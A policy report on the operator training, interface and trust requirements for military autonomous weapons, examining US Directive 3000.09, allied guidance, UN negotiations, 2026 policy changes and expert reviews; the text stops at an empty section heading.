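# Operator proficiency, interaction and trust requirements in military autonomous systems

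## Operators, autonomous systems and the terms of the requirements

Military autonomous systems are weapons, vehicles and vessels that carry out part of their task without step-by-step human direction. That part may be as small as holding a drone on course after its radio link fails, or as large as finding a target, choosing it and firing. A person still decides to switch the system on, and someone usually watches it work. Armed forces therefore set requirements for people as well as machines. These cover how a system must behave, what its operators must be able to do, how the two exchange information, and how far operators should rely on the system's output.

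These systems are now a major part of military planning. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article also gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, though that includes manually flown drones as well as those with some autonomy.

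### The range of systems

Air defence has relied on automation for decades. A ship or missile battery facing many missiles at once may have only seconds to respond, too little time for an operator to approve each shot. Its defences therefore have an automatic mode, in which software classifies radar contacts and launches interceptors while an operator watches and can stop it. A well-known example is the US Army's Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

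A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives on it and explodes. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) cites it as evidence that the capacity for full autonomy is older than many people realise.

Drones may carry weapons or only cameras. In June 2025, Ukraine sent armed quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each aircraft could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. A reconnaissance drone may use much of the same flight software, but it falls under different rules because the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy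 in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, excludes unarmed platforms.

A stand-in for the US Army's planned Robotic Combat Vehicle fired live ammunition in a 2021 exercise. The US Navy has an uncrewed ship, Sea Hunter, which the trade publication Breaking Defense still classed as experimental when the Pentagon reissued its directive in early 2023.

Some of the most consequential autonomous systems consist only of software. They can sift surveillance data, propose targets and pass them to the nearest weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from a Washington think tank, argues that this whole chain should be treated as a weapon system. Current US definitions apply to weapons, and it is unclear whether they cover a program that only advises a commander. Either way, the operator faces much the same difficulty of judging in limited time whether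 to act on a machine's output.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The US definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The current text omits "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

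A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The definition still allows it to find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The label is therefore a poor guide to technical sophistication. A drone with extensive image-recognition software can be semi-autonomous, while the Harpy, which uses technology from the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous.

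An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The weapon still counts as autonomous because it can select and attack targets if the operator does nothing.

The term "specific target group" in these definitions is hard to apply in practice. The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security discusses a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

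A weapon can also change class without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. That account rests on the manufacturer's word. If it is right, a new operating procedure and perhaps a software setting would be enough to make the same aircraft an autonomous weapon, and the operator's job would change from approving attacks to stopping bad ones. Outsiders can struggle to establish a weapon's class even after it has been used. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone engaging convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which the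 manufacturer disputes.

Public debate more often describes human control in terms of a "loop". A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. The first two correspond only roughly to semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, because the phrases don't specify which decision the human controls. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on Bloomberg reporting, shows how much the meaning can vary. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes "human in the loop" as the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and discusses future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor it. A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements could be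 true of a weapon that selects its own targets, if a person had ordered the mission. The US directive does not use the phrase.

Other governments and researchers define autonomy differently. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction" (quoted in Krause, 2021, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*). A munition that homes on radar signals would hardly meet that test, though it may well meet the American one. Krause prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on the command relationship between operator and machine, the decisions the operator hands over, and the maturity and reliability of the technology. Some engineers instead use a ten-point scale, running from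 a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything. Anyone comparing two documents has to check how each defines the word before concluding that they disagree.

Even the American terms may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears to have published no new text by early December.

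### The people and what passes between them and the machine

An operator runs a platform or weapon system, while a commander authorises or directs its use. In a missile battery, the commander might decide that the threat justifies the automatic mode, and the operator watches the tracks at the console. They need different knowledge because the commander must understand what the system is likely to do over the next hour, given the location and nearby aircraft, and the operator must notice within seconds if it does something else. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs.

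The human-machine interface consists of the displays and controls. Human-machine interaction also includes the division of tasks, the timing and the procedures. Two crews with identical consoles can have very different interactions if one crew has a minute to object to an attack and the other has five seconds, or if each operator watches one drone in the first crew and ten in the second. The Department of Defense lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure, alongside human error and malfunction, so a failure can arise from the interaction even when the machine works and the operator is competent.

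A good exchange should achieve transparency and situation awareness. Transparency is how well the system shows users its status, intentions, reasons and uncertainty. Situation awareness is the user's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A transparent display should help situation awareness, but an operator may still lose track if the screen shows more than they have time to take in.

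### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an operator's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome matters and is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that trust in a given task and setting. The British research programme behind Krause's review makes the same distinction in aiming for systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Neither guarantees the other. Kiernan's *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems* cites research in which operators lost trust in properly functioning automation only because it did not behave as they expected.

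Suppose a ship's automatic defence classifies incoming aircraft almost perfectly on the open ocean but gets one in ten wrong near a busy airline route. An operator who lets it run unchecked near the airline route trusts it too much, and it may fire on an airliner. Another operator, shaken by a false alarm near the coast, trusts it too little and insists on checking every track by hand once the ship is back on the open ocean. A real missile may then arrive before the check is finished. A campaign simply to raise trust would help the second operator but make the first more dangerous. With calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness in the current conditions, both operators would rely on it more on the open ocean than near the airline route.

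The US Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Forces must reduce the probability of such engagements to an acceptable level, but the Department adds that this does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging targets.

Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the system's output. It often follows trust, but not always. An operator with serious doubts may let the system fire because there is no time to do anything else, and one with complete confidence may check every target because the rules require it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators did. Automation bias is a pattern of reliance in which operators tend to follow an automated output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence.

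Designers can lead operators to trust a system too much or too little. Krause, drawing on earlier work, describes a mismatch between what a system can handle unaided and how much freedom it has to act. Giving a weak system wide freedom encourages operators to trust it too much. When designers tightly restrict a capable system, operators rely on it too little and the force loses much of the system's value.

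### From objective to requirement

A behavioural objective is what a system, or a system and its operator together, must be seen to do in use. A design requirement is a testable property that the hardware, software, interface or procedure must have to help meet that objective.

One objective is that an operator can stop a wrong engagement. If an air-defence system has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and is about to fire, the operator needs a display that shows which track the software has selected, its classification and the time left before firing. The operator also needs a control that can cancel the engagement in that time. These are design requirements, and engineers can test them on a bench.

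The display and the control are of little use to someone who cannot recognise a doubtful classification or is unsure of having the authority to overrule the machine. They require operator proficiency, the demonstrated ability to use a system correctly, recognise its limits and act when it fails. Hegseth made a similar point in a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the necessary training in place.

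A trial of the objective has to test the display, the operator and the control together. Testers might add a friendly aircraft to a simulated raid without warning the crew, then record how often and how quickly the crew cancels the shot. An example with invented figures shows why testing each part separately is not enough. Suppose a cancel command works only within 12 seconds of the software picking a target. The display takes 2 seconds to update, a trained operator needs 6 to spot the error, and the control takes 1 to act, which leaves 3 seconds to spare. If the operator moves to a remote post whose data link adds 4 seconds, the total rises to 13 and the command comes too late to stop the missile, even though the display, the operator and the control all perform as they did before.

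Objectives can be deliberately vague. The central US objective is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats explained in 2016 that a fixed definition would not work because the right level depends on the setting. As a result, nobody can test "appropriate" directly. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would break the phrase into parts: supervision by operators, a means to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. An engineer could start work from that list, but would still need to know how fast the intervention must be and how much data is adequate.

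Official documents seldom sort their statements in this way. They use labels such as policy, principle, guideline or tenet, and one label may cover both levels. The "policy" clauses of the US directive, for example, contain both the broad aim of human judgment and the specific requirement that operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The statements also vary in legal weight. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memorandum, and the official who led a congressional audit of them told reporters that they lack the force of a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

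### The kinds of evidence

Rules establish what a force has ordered, which may differ from what its crews do. Expert reviews by governments and academics are useful for finding gaps in the rules and proposing remedies, but their recommendations depend on the quality of the evidence behind them. Theory explains why a problem should be expected and can be applied to systems that no one has built yet. Experiments can show that a particular display or warning changes behaviour, because the researcher controls everything else, but the participants are often volunteers at a simulator. Surveys measure attitudes across many people. Krause found in 2021 that there was little research on trust within the armed forces, so confident claims about what soldiers trust deserve some suspicion.

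Investigations reconstruct what happened to crews under real pressure in more detail than any other source, but they follow failures and seldom show how often the same arrangement worked. Field trials use the actual equipment and trained operators, so they come closest to testing an entire objective if the conditions are realistic.

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects to check whether the department was following its own rules. Four of the 10 said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, KJZZ reports. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent the rest. The answers do show that a force can publish a principle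 and then leave it out of the requirements for a weapon.

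## What military rules require of systems and operators

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It binds every part of the department, from the engineers who design a weapon to the commanders who use it, and it also covers semi-autonomous weapons. An update was ordered in June 2026, but no text had appeared by 4 December, so the 2023 version remained in force.

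Nobody can directly test the directive's central aim of "appropriate levels of human judgment", so its practical content comes mostly from narrower clauses. These cover how the weapon behaves, what the operator can see and do at the console, and what the people involved know about the system.

### Ending an engagement or referring it back

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant limits. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing. For example, if a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for enemy radars for 20 minutes and it finds none, it may not move on to the next valley unless an operator approves. If jamming has cut its radio link, it cannot receive that approval and must stop. The directive leaves designers to decide whether it then flies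 home or disarms itself and crashes.

The 2012 version of this clause mentioned only time. Area matters too, because a fast drone can stay within a 20-minute limit and still attack something far from where anyone expected the drone to be. The clause also puts a burden on the commander, because software can only apply an intention that someone has turned into coordinates, times and target descriptions. An order to "defend the base" is not precise enough.

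Weapons must also work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failure. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to include a "perceived" loss of function as well as an actual one, and the causes it lists include jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Read literally, the definition covers an operator's mistaken belief that the system has frozen, so designers should try to prevent that too.

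The directive does not require that an operator be able to recall every autonomous weapon after launch. Operator-supervised systems allow this by definition, but other autonomous weapons need not. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, call for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. They do not require a person to do this, so a munition that detects its own fault and shuts down might comply.

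The 2012 text also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, these weapons could not attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no equivalent clause. This probably changes less than it seems to, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link does not meet the definition of semi-autonomous and would have to be treated as autonomous.

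### What the operator sees and controls

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. The Department of Defense gives the example of a display that shows which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. An operator who thinks the console is waiting for approval when it is counting down to launch loses the chance to exercise judgment. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

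Because the requirement refers to trained operators, a console that confuses a newcomer can still comply if the training course is good enough. A force can therefore meet the requirement with a simpler display or a longer course, and cutting the course could put an unchanged console out of compliance.

Status feedback also falls short of full transparency. A display might show that a weapon is armed, tracking and ready to fire without showing why the software classified a track as hostile, or with what confidence. A separate clause comes closer to requiring reasons, calling for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But the relevant personnel could be engineers reading logs afterwards, so the clause does not guarantee that the operator gets an explanation in time to decide.

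That clause was new in 2023. The 2012 directive did not require explainable technology, and it called for "traceable" feedback where the current text has "transparent". Neither version defines its term. In ordinary engineering use, traceable feedback lets someone follow a status message back to its source, while transparent feedback is clear to the person looking at it. On that reading, the revision moved the emphasis from reconstructing events to understanding them as they happen. The 2023 text still covers traceability as one of the five AI principles it incorporates.

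### What operators and commanders must know

Each military service must certify that its operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The training should enable them to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and its limits in realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

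These requirements are sensible but weaker than a requirement for proficiency. A training certificate does not establish that someone can spot a misclassified aircraft. The certification clause also covers only operators. The directive requires commanders to understand the system but does not require anyone to certify that they do. Yet in a missile battery the commander may choose the automatic mode, which is arguably the more consequential decision. The services may set stricter rules of their own.

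The term "periodically" has no defined interval. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires new tests of any change to the system to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. It has no matching requirement to retrain the crew. A software update that changes how the system ranks targets could therefore pass every safety test and still leave operators with an outdated idea of what the system will do.

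One clause requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and operator training. If a crew has only practised defending a fixed site, its commander should not take the same weapon on a moving convoy on the assumption that the crew's existing certificate covers that use.

### Senior review before development and before fielding

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The officials must verify mostly designs and plans at the first review and finished work at the second.

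| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities needed to allow it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The system will stay within the intended limits, stop, or consult the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
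| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Interface | No separate item | It is understandable, transparent about status, and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
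| Training | No separate item | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and operators and commanders use them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Only the second review explicitly covers the interface and training. By then the service has paid for a design, and a confusing console will be expensive to change. Reviewers could raise the problem in the first review, which covers how people will exercise judgment in the planned use of the weapon, but they aren't required to examine the interface or training at that stage.

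A weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A change in the number of weapons each operator supervises would not by itself trigger a review, even though going from one drone per operator to ten could change the operator's job more than a software update would.

### Exemptions, exclusions and the waiver

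The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, and that target only materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only materiel;
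- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might.

These weapons skip the review by senior officials, but the rest of the directive still applies to them. Their operators need certified training and their interfaces must meet the same standard. In practice, the service that wants the weapon has more say over whether it has met those requirements. The second exemption would cover a Patriot battery defending an occupied base, a type of system that has been in service for decades and has made some fatal errors. There is a case for treating it differently, because it works in a small area, against incoming objects, with someone watching. However, the exemption only assumes that the person watching can actually intervene.

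The exemptions depend on intended use. Department guidance must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Commanders then need specific approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

In cases of urgent military need, senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checklists. The duties to design an understandable interface, certify operators and carry out a legal review still apply, because they also appear in other parts of the directive. However, the three senior officials do not check that a weapon with a waiver meets these requirements.

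The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. An unarmed reconnaissance drone therefore need not meet the interface clause, even if its software picks out the building that an armed drone will strike an hour later. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that AI can influence the decisions leading to a strike while leaving a human formally responsible for the final decision, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

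### No numerical standard

The directive sets no numerical standard of proficiency or trust, such as a pass mark, maximum reaction time, minimum number of training hours or acceptable rate of missed errors. The Department of Defense does assign the job of setting numbers for the machine. Its under secretary for research and engineering oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive has no equivalent instruction for the operator.

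Trust is even less visible in the rules. Testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as intended, but this means the institution's confidence. The standard does not specify how much an operator should rely on the system on a given day, or how to detect over-reliance.

A single numerical standard for operator performance would not suit a directive that covers both hand-launched drones and missile batteries. Six seconds to recognise a mistake might be ample for one and far too short for the other. The numbers have to come from each weapon's own requirements and training standards, so a weapon can comply with every clause of the directive without anyone outside the programme knowing how good its crews need to be.

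### British, Australian and NATO guidance

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout defence, including the analysis software and unarmed drones that the American directive does not cover because it focuses on weapons. An older autonomous weapon that follows fixed rules might not count as AI under JSP 936, but the American directive would still cover it.

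JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principle of understanding comes closest to an interface requirement. The relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to gain it. This goes further than requiring feedback on status, because it also covers outputs such as "hostile aircraft", which an operator needs to question. The principle of responsibility calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as hard to test as the American phrase.

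Australia's best-known contribution is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a research report rather than binding policy. It groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and unusually treats trust as a separate subject. It also gives project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for an assurance plan. These tools prompt teams to ask how operators will come to trust a system, but teams must decide for themselves what counts as a good answer.

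NATO members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the alliance revised its AI strategy in 2024. One of the principles, governability, covers appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. Much of this resembles the American AI principles of 2020. Shared wording should help allies work together, but it does not mean that British and American operators have had equivalent training.

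### "Human judgment" against "meaningful human control"

Human Rights Watch reviewed the revised American directive in 2023 and found its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak. The rival standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Campaigners want a treaty to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

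The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", is just as ambiguous, according to Just Security. Human Rights Watch tried to make it more specific in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020). On its account, the person in charge should understand the weapon and the surroundings and have time to deliberate. The technology should be predictable and reliable, and someone should be able to intervene after activation. Limits on how long and how widely the weapon operates also count towards control.

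The American directive already covers much of this, with its own clauses on understanding, reliability, time and area. The biggest practical difference is whether a human must be able to intervene after activation. For example, a missile might fly to a patch of sea, search for an enemy warship and attack it with no radio link to anyone. Under the American standard, the commander may have exercised enough judgment by studying the area, knowing the missile's limits and deciding to launch. A strict version of meaningful human control would forbid the missile because nobody can call it back. A looser version might allow it if the patch of sea were small, the search were short and no civilian ships were nearby.

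Michael Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, has given the fullest defence of the American wording. He explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required* (2025) that the directive deliberately omits any requirement for a human in the loop. Requiring a person to approve every shot would forbid the automatic defences that ships have relied on for decades. He and Nguyen argue in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the right approach is to keep humans responsible and accountable.

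Someone can be responsible for a decision without having had much control over it. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers at the September hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A person supervising several systems may not recognise a bad recommendation in time and may lack the information or ability to challenge it.

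Her argument is a problem for both sides because it shows how little "human judgment" can mean and undermines the idea that a human in the loop makes a weapon safe. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that policymakers should consider not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. These questions are closer to the directive's clauses on interfaces, testing and training than to either slogan. There is still disagreement over whether a person must be able to stop the weapon after launch, and whether a government should be free to decide that for itself.

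The American directive requires approval for autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so the decision rests with the government. Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and had found no reports to the contrary by July 2026. A weapon in this category stays unauthorised until someone approves it. Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, is one candidate for a future review.

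### The UN talks

States have argued over the same issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and created a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. In 2023 it agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give its users appropriate training and instructions. The American directive already requires similar measures.

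The group then received a mandate to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. Its 2025 draft text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines both camps' terms. The compromise may get more states to sign, but it does not specify what a crew must be able to do.

The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a 2026 target for a binding treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the core goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagreed over how to define the weapons. A review conference was due later that year, and its final document would supersede this assessment of the legal position.

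### The changes of 2026

American practice changed during 2026, although the directive did not. The joint targeting doctrine approved in April discusses a future shift from humans initiating actions to humans monitoring an AI that initiates them. Someone who initiates an attack needs good information about the target, while someone who monitors the system needs to know quickly when it is about to do something wrong. The directive's interface and training clauses apply to a weapon in either case, but a console and training course suited to initiating attacks may not suit monitoring.

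On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days. The update must ensure that the adoption of AI respects the chain of command, but the memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment" or indicate whether to keep the phrase. Horowitz said in June that an update was already expected and made sense given the pace of technical change, but that its substance was unknown. On 16 September, about two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the department's policy. The substance of the update was no clearer in December.

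The memorandum requires that AI for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This wording is closer to control than the directive's central aim, but it doesn't specify who must monitor the system or how fast they must act. The memorandum also set an early October deadline for standard testing methods and a national security AI curriculum, which should teach staff to use AI systems and understand their limitations. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable.

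Another clause in the memorandum grew out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop a term barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. The clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Operators could benefit, because a supplier's unannounced update might make their training obsolete, but the clause doesn't require anyone to tell them about changes the government has approved.

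Horowitz thought the memorandum mostly continued the Biden administration's policy, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum more harshly for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Congress may put some of these requirements into law, which would make them harder for a defence secretary to change. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also urges lawmakers to use the 2027 defence bill for this purpose. MeriTalk's *House Passes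 FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after an attempt to open debate in the Senate failed. The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents across the defence department, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence about how operators and systems fail together.

The Pentagon has been speeding up approvals for counter-drone weapons. In a memorandum of 28 September, Hegseth set a 10-day target for legal reviews and told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, ExecutiveGov reports. Officials must accept another service's test results and can grant interim approvals if testing indicates low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone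 guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the memorandum.

Many counter-drone weapons probably already qualify for the directive's local-defence exemption, so the safety and legal reviews are among the main checks they face before use. Sharing test results makes sense for the hardware, since a radar that passed its tests with the Navy should work much the same for the Army. It makes less sense for the crew, because a Navy trial showing that a cancel button works does not show that an Army operator who took a different course will press it in time.

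## What government and academic reviews recommend

Military rules leave most of the detail to individual weapons programmes, so engineers designing displays and officers planning crew training have to look elsewhere for advice. Expert panels, research institutes and academics have published plenty of it since 2012. Most of them want operators to train with the machine, be able to see what it is about to do, and trust it only as far as its performance justifies. They disagree about whether to sort systems into levels of autonomy, whether the main problem is too little trust, and how many machines one person can supervise.

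### How the reviewers worked

The Defense Science Board, which gives the Pentagon independent advice, produced two of the most detailed studies. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is based on a task force's briefings and site visits. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) is based on briefings to a second panel about military programmes, commercial work and activity abroad. This method collects a lot of practical experience, but people who brief a panel on their own programme have reasons to present it favourably.

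The Pentagon also asked both panels how to use autonomy more. Murphy and Shields (2012), the first panel's co-chairs, write in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* that they had to look for "more aggressive application of autonomy", among other things. Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, quotes similar instructions to the second panel to find obstacles to "greater operational use". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”*, points out that this panel did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth. Both studies are therefore better guides to fielding autonomous systems well than to deciding whether to field them.

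The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) came from the office of its chief scientist, Mica Endsley, an engineer best known for her model of situation awareness. It proposed that airmen and machines work as teams and pass control back and forth as conditions change. Endsley later chaired the National Academies committee that wrote *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviewed existing research for the Air Force and mainly set out an agenda for further studies rather than design rules.

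*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), from CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy, takes a more practical approach. It sorts policies and ethical principles into 13 dimensions, then breaks those down into questions that engineers and commanders can answer about a particular system. For example, the principle of responsibility might lead to a question about who has authority over a drone after one ship hands it to another. An earlier paper, CNA (2017), shows why such questions are useful. It found a disconnect between the design of autonomous systems and the plans for using them. For instance, engineers designing a console have to guess how many drones each operator will watch if nobody has decided.

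Two institutes studied the subject from an arms control perspective. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) came from a joint project of the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It drew on a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm and further research. Puscas interviewed eight experts for *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. She also used examples from the vehicle industry, because far more research exists on ordinary automation than on autonomous weapons.

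The remaining reviewers worked mainly from publications. Krause, a doctoral researcher at the University of Southampton, relied mostly on government papers and similar reports for a review he describes as "exploratory and cursory", which is part of a series edited at King's College London. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, at Southampton and the defence company Thales, searched four databases and got 932 results for their 2022 review, *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* They sorted the relevant literature into seven themes: decision support systems, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of tasks and roles, accountability, and situation awareness.

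Those seven themes partly reflect how the researchers searched, since they ran a separate search for accountability because they already considered it important. Their search for maritime studies returned two articles from one major database and none from another, so much of their advice about uncrewed ships comes from research on drones and aircraft. They argue that the comparison is fair because the operator in both cases supervises a distant machine without feeling it move. They acknowledge that drones travel much faster, which gives their operators less time to decide.

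In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) started with 10,354 studies, cut them to 629 after reading the abstracts, and analysed 45 in depth, though their table lists 46. They label 26 of those as position papers, which argue for a view, and only three as surveys, one of which sampled the American public rather than soldiers. The review gives a good picture of specialists' concerns, but it can't establish how often operators trust a weapon too much.

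Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, compared 12 earlier reviews covering defence, medicine and industry. By their count, nine did not discuss testbeds, the simulated or physical settings where researchers can try out a human-machine team. They gave their own survey full marks in every category, so the scoring probably warrants some caution.

### Training operators with the machine

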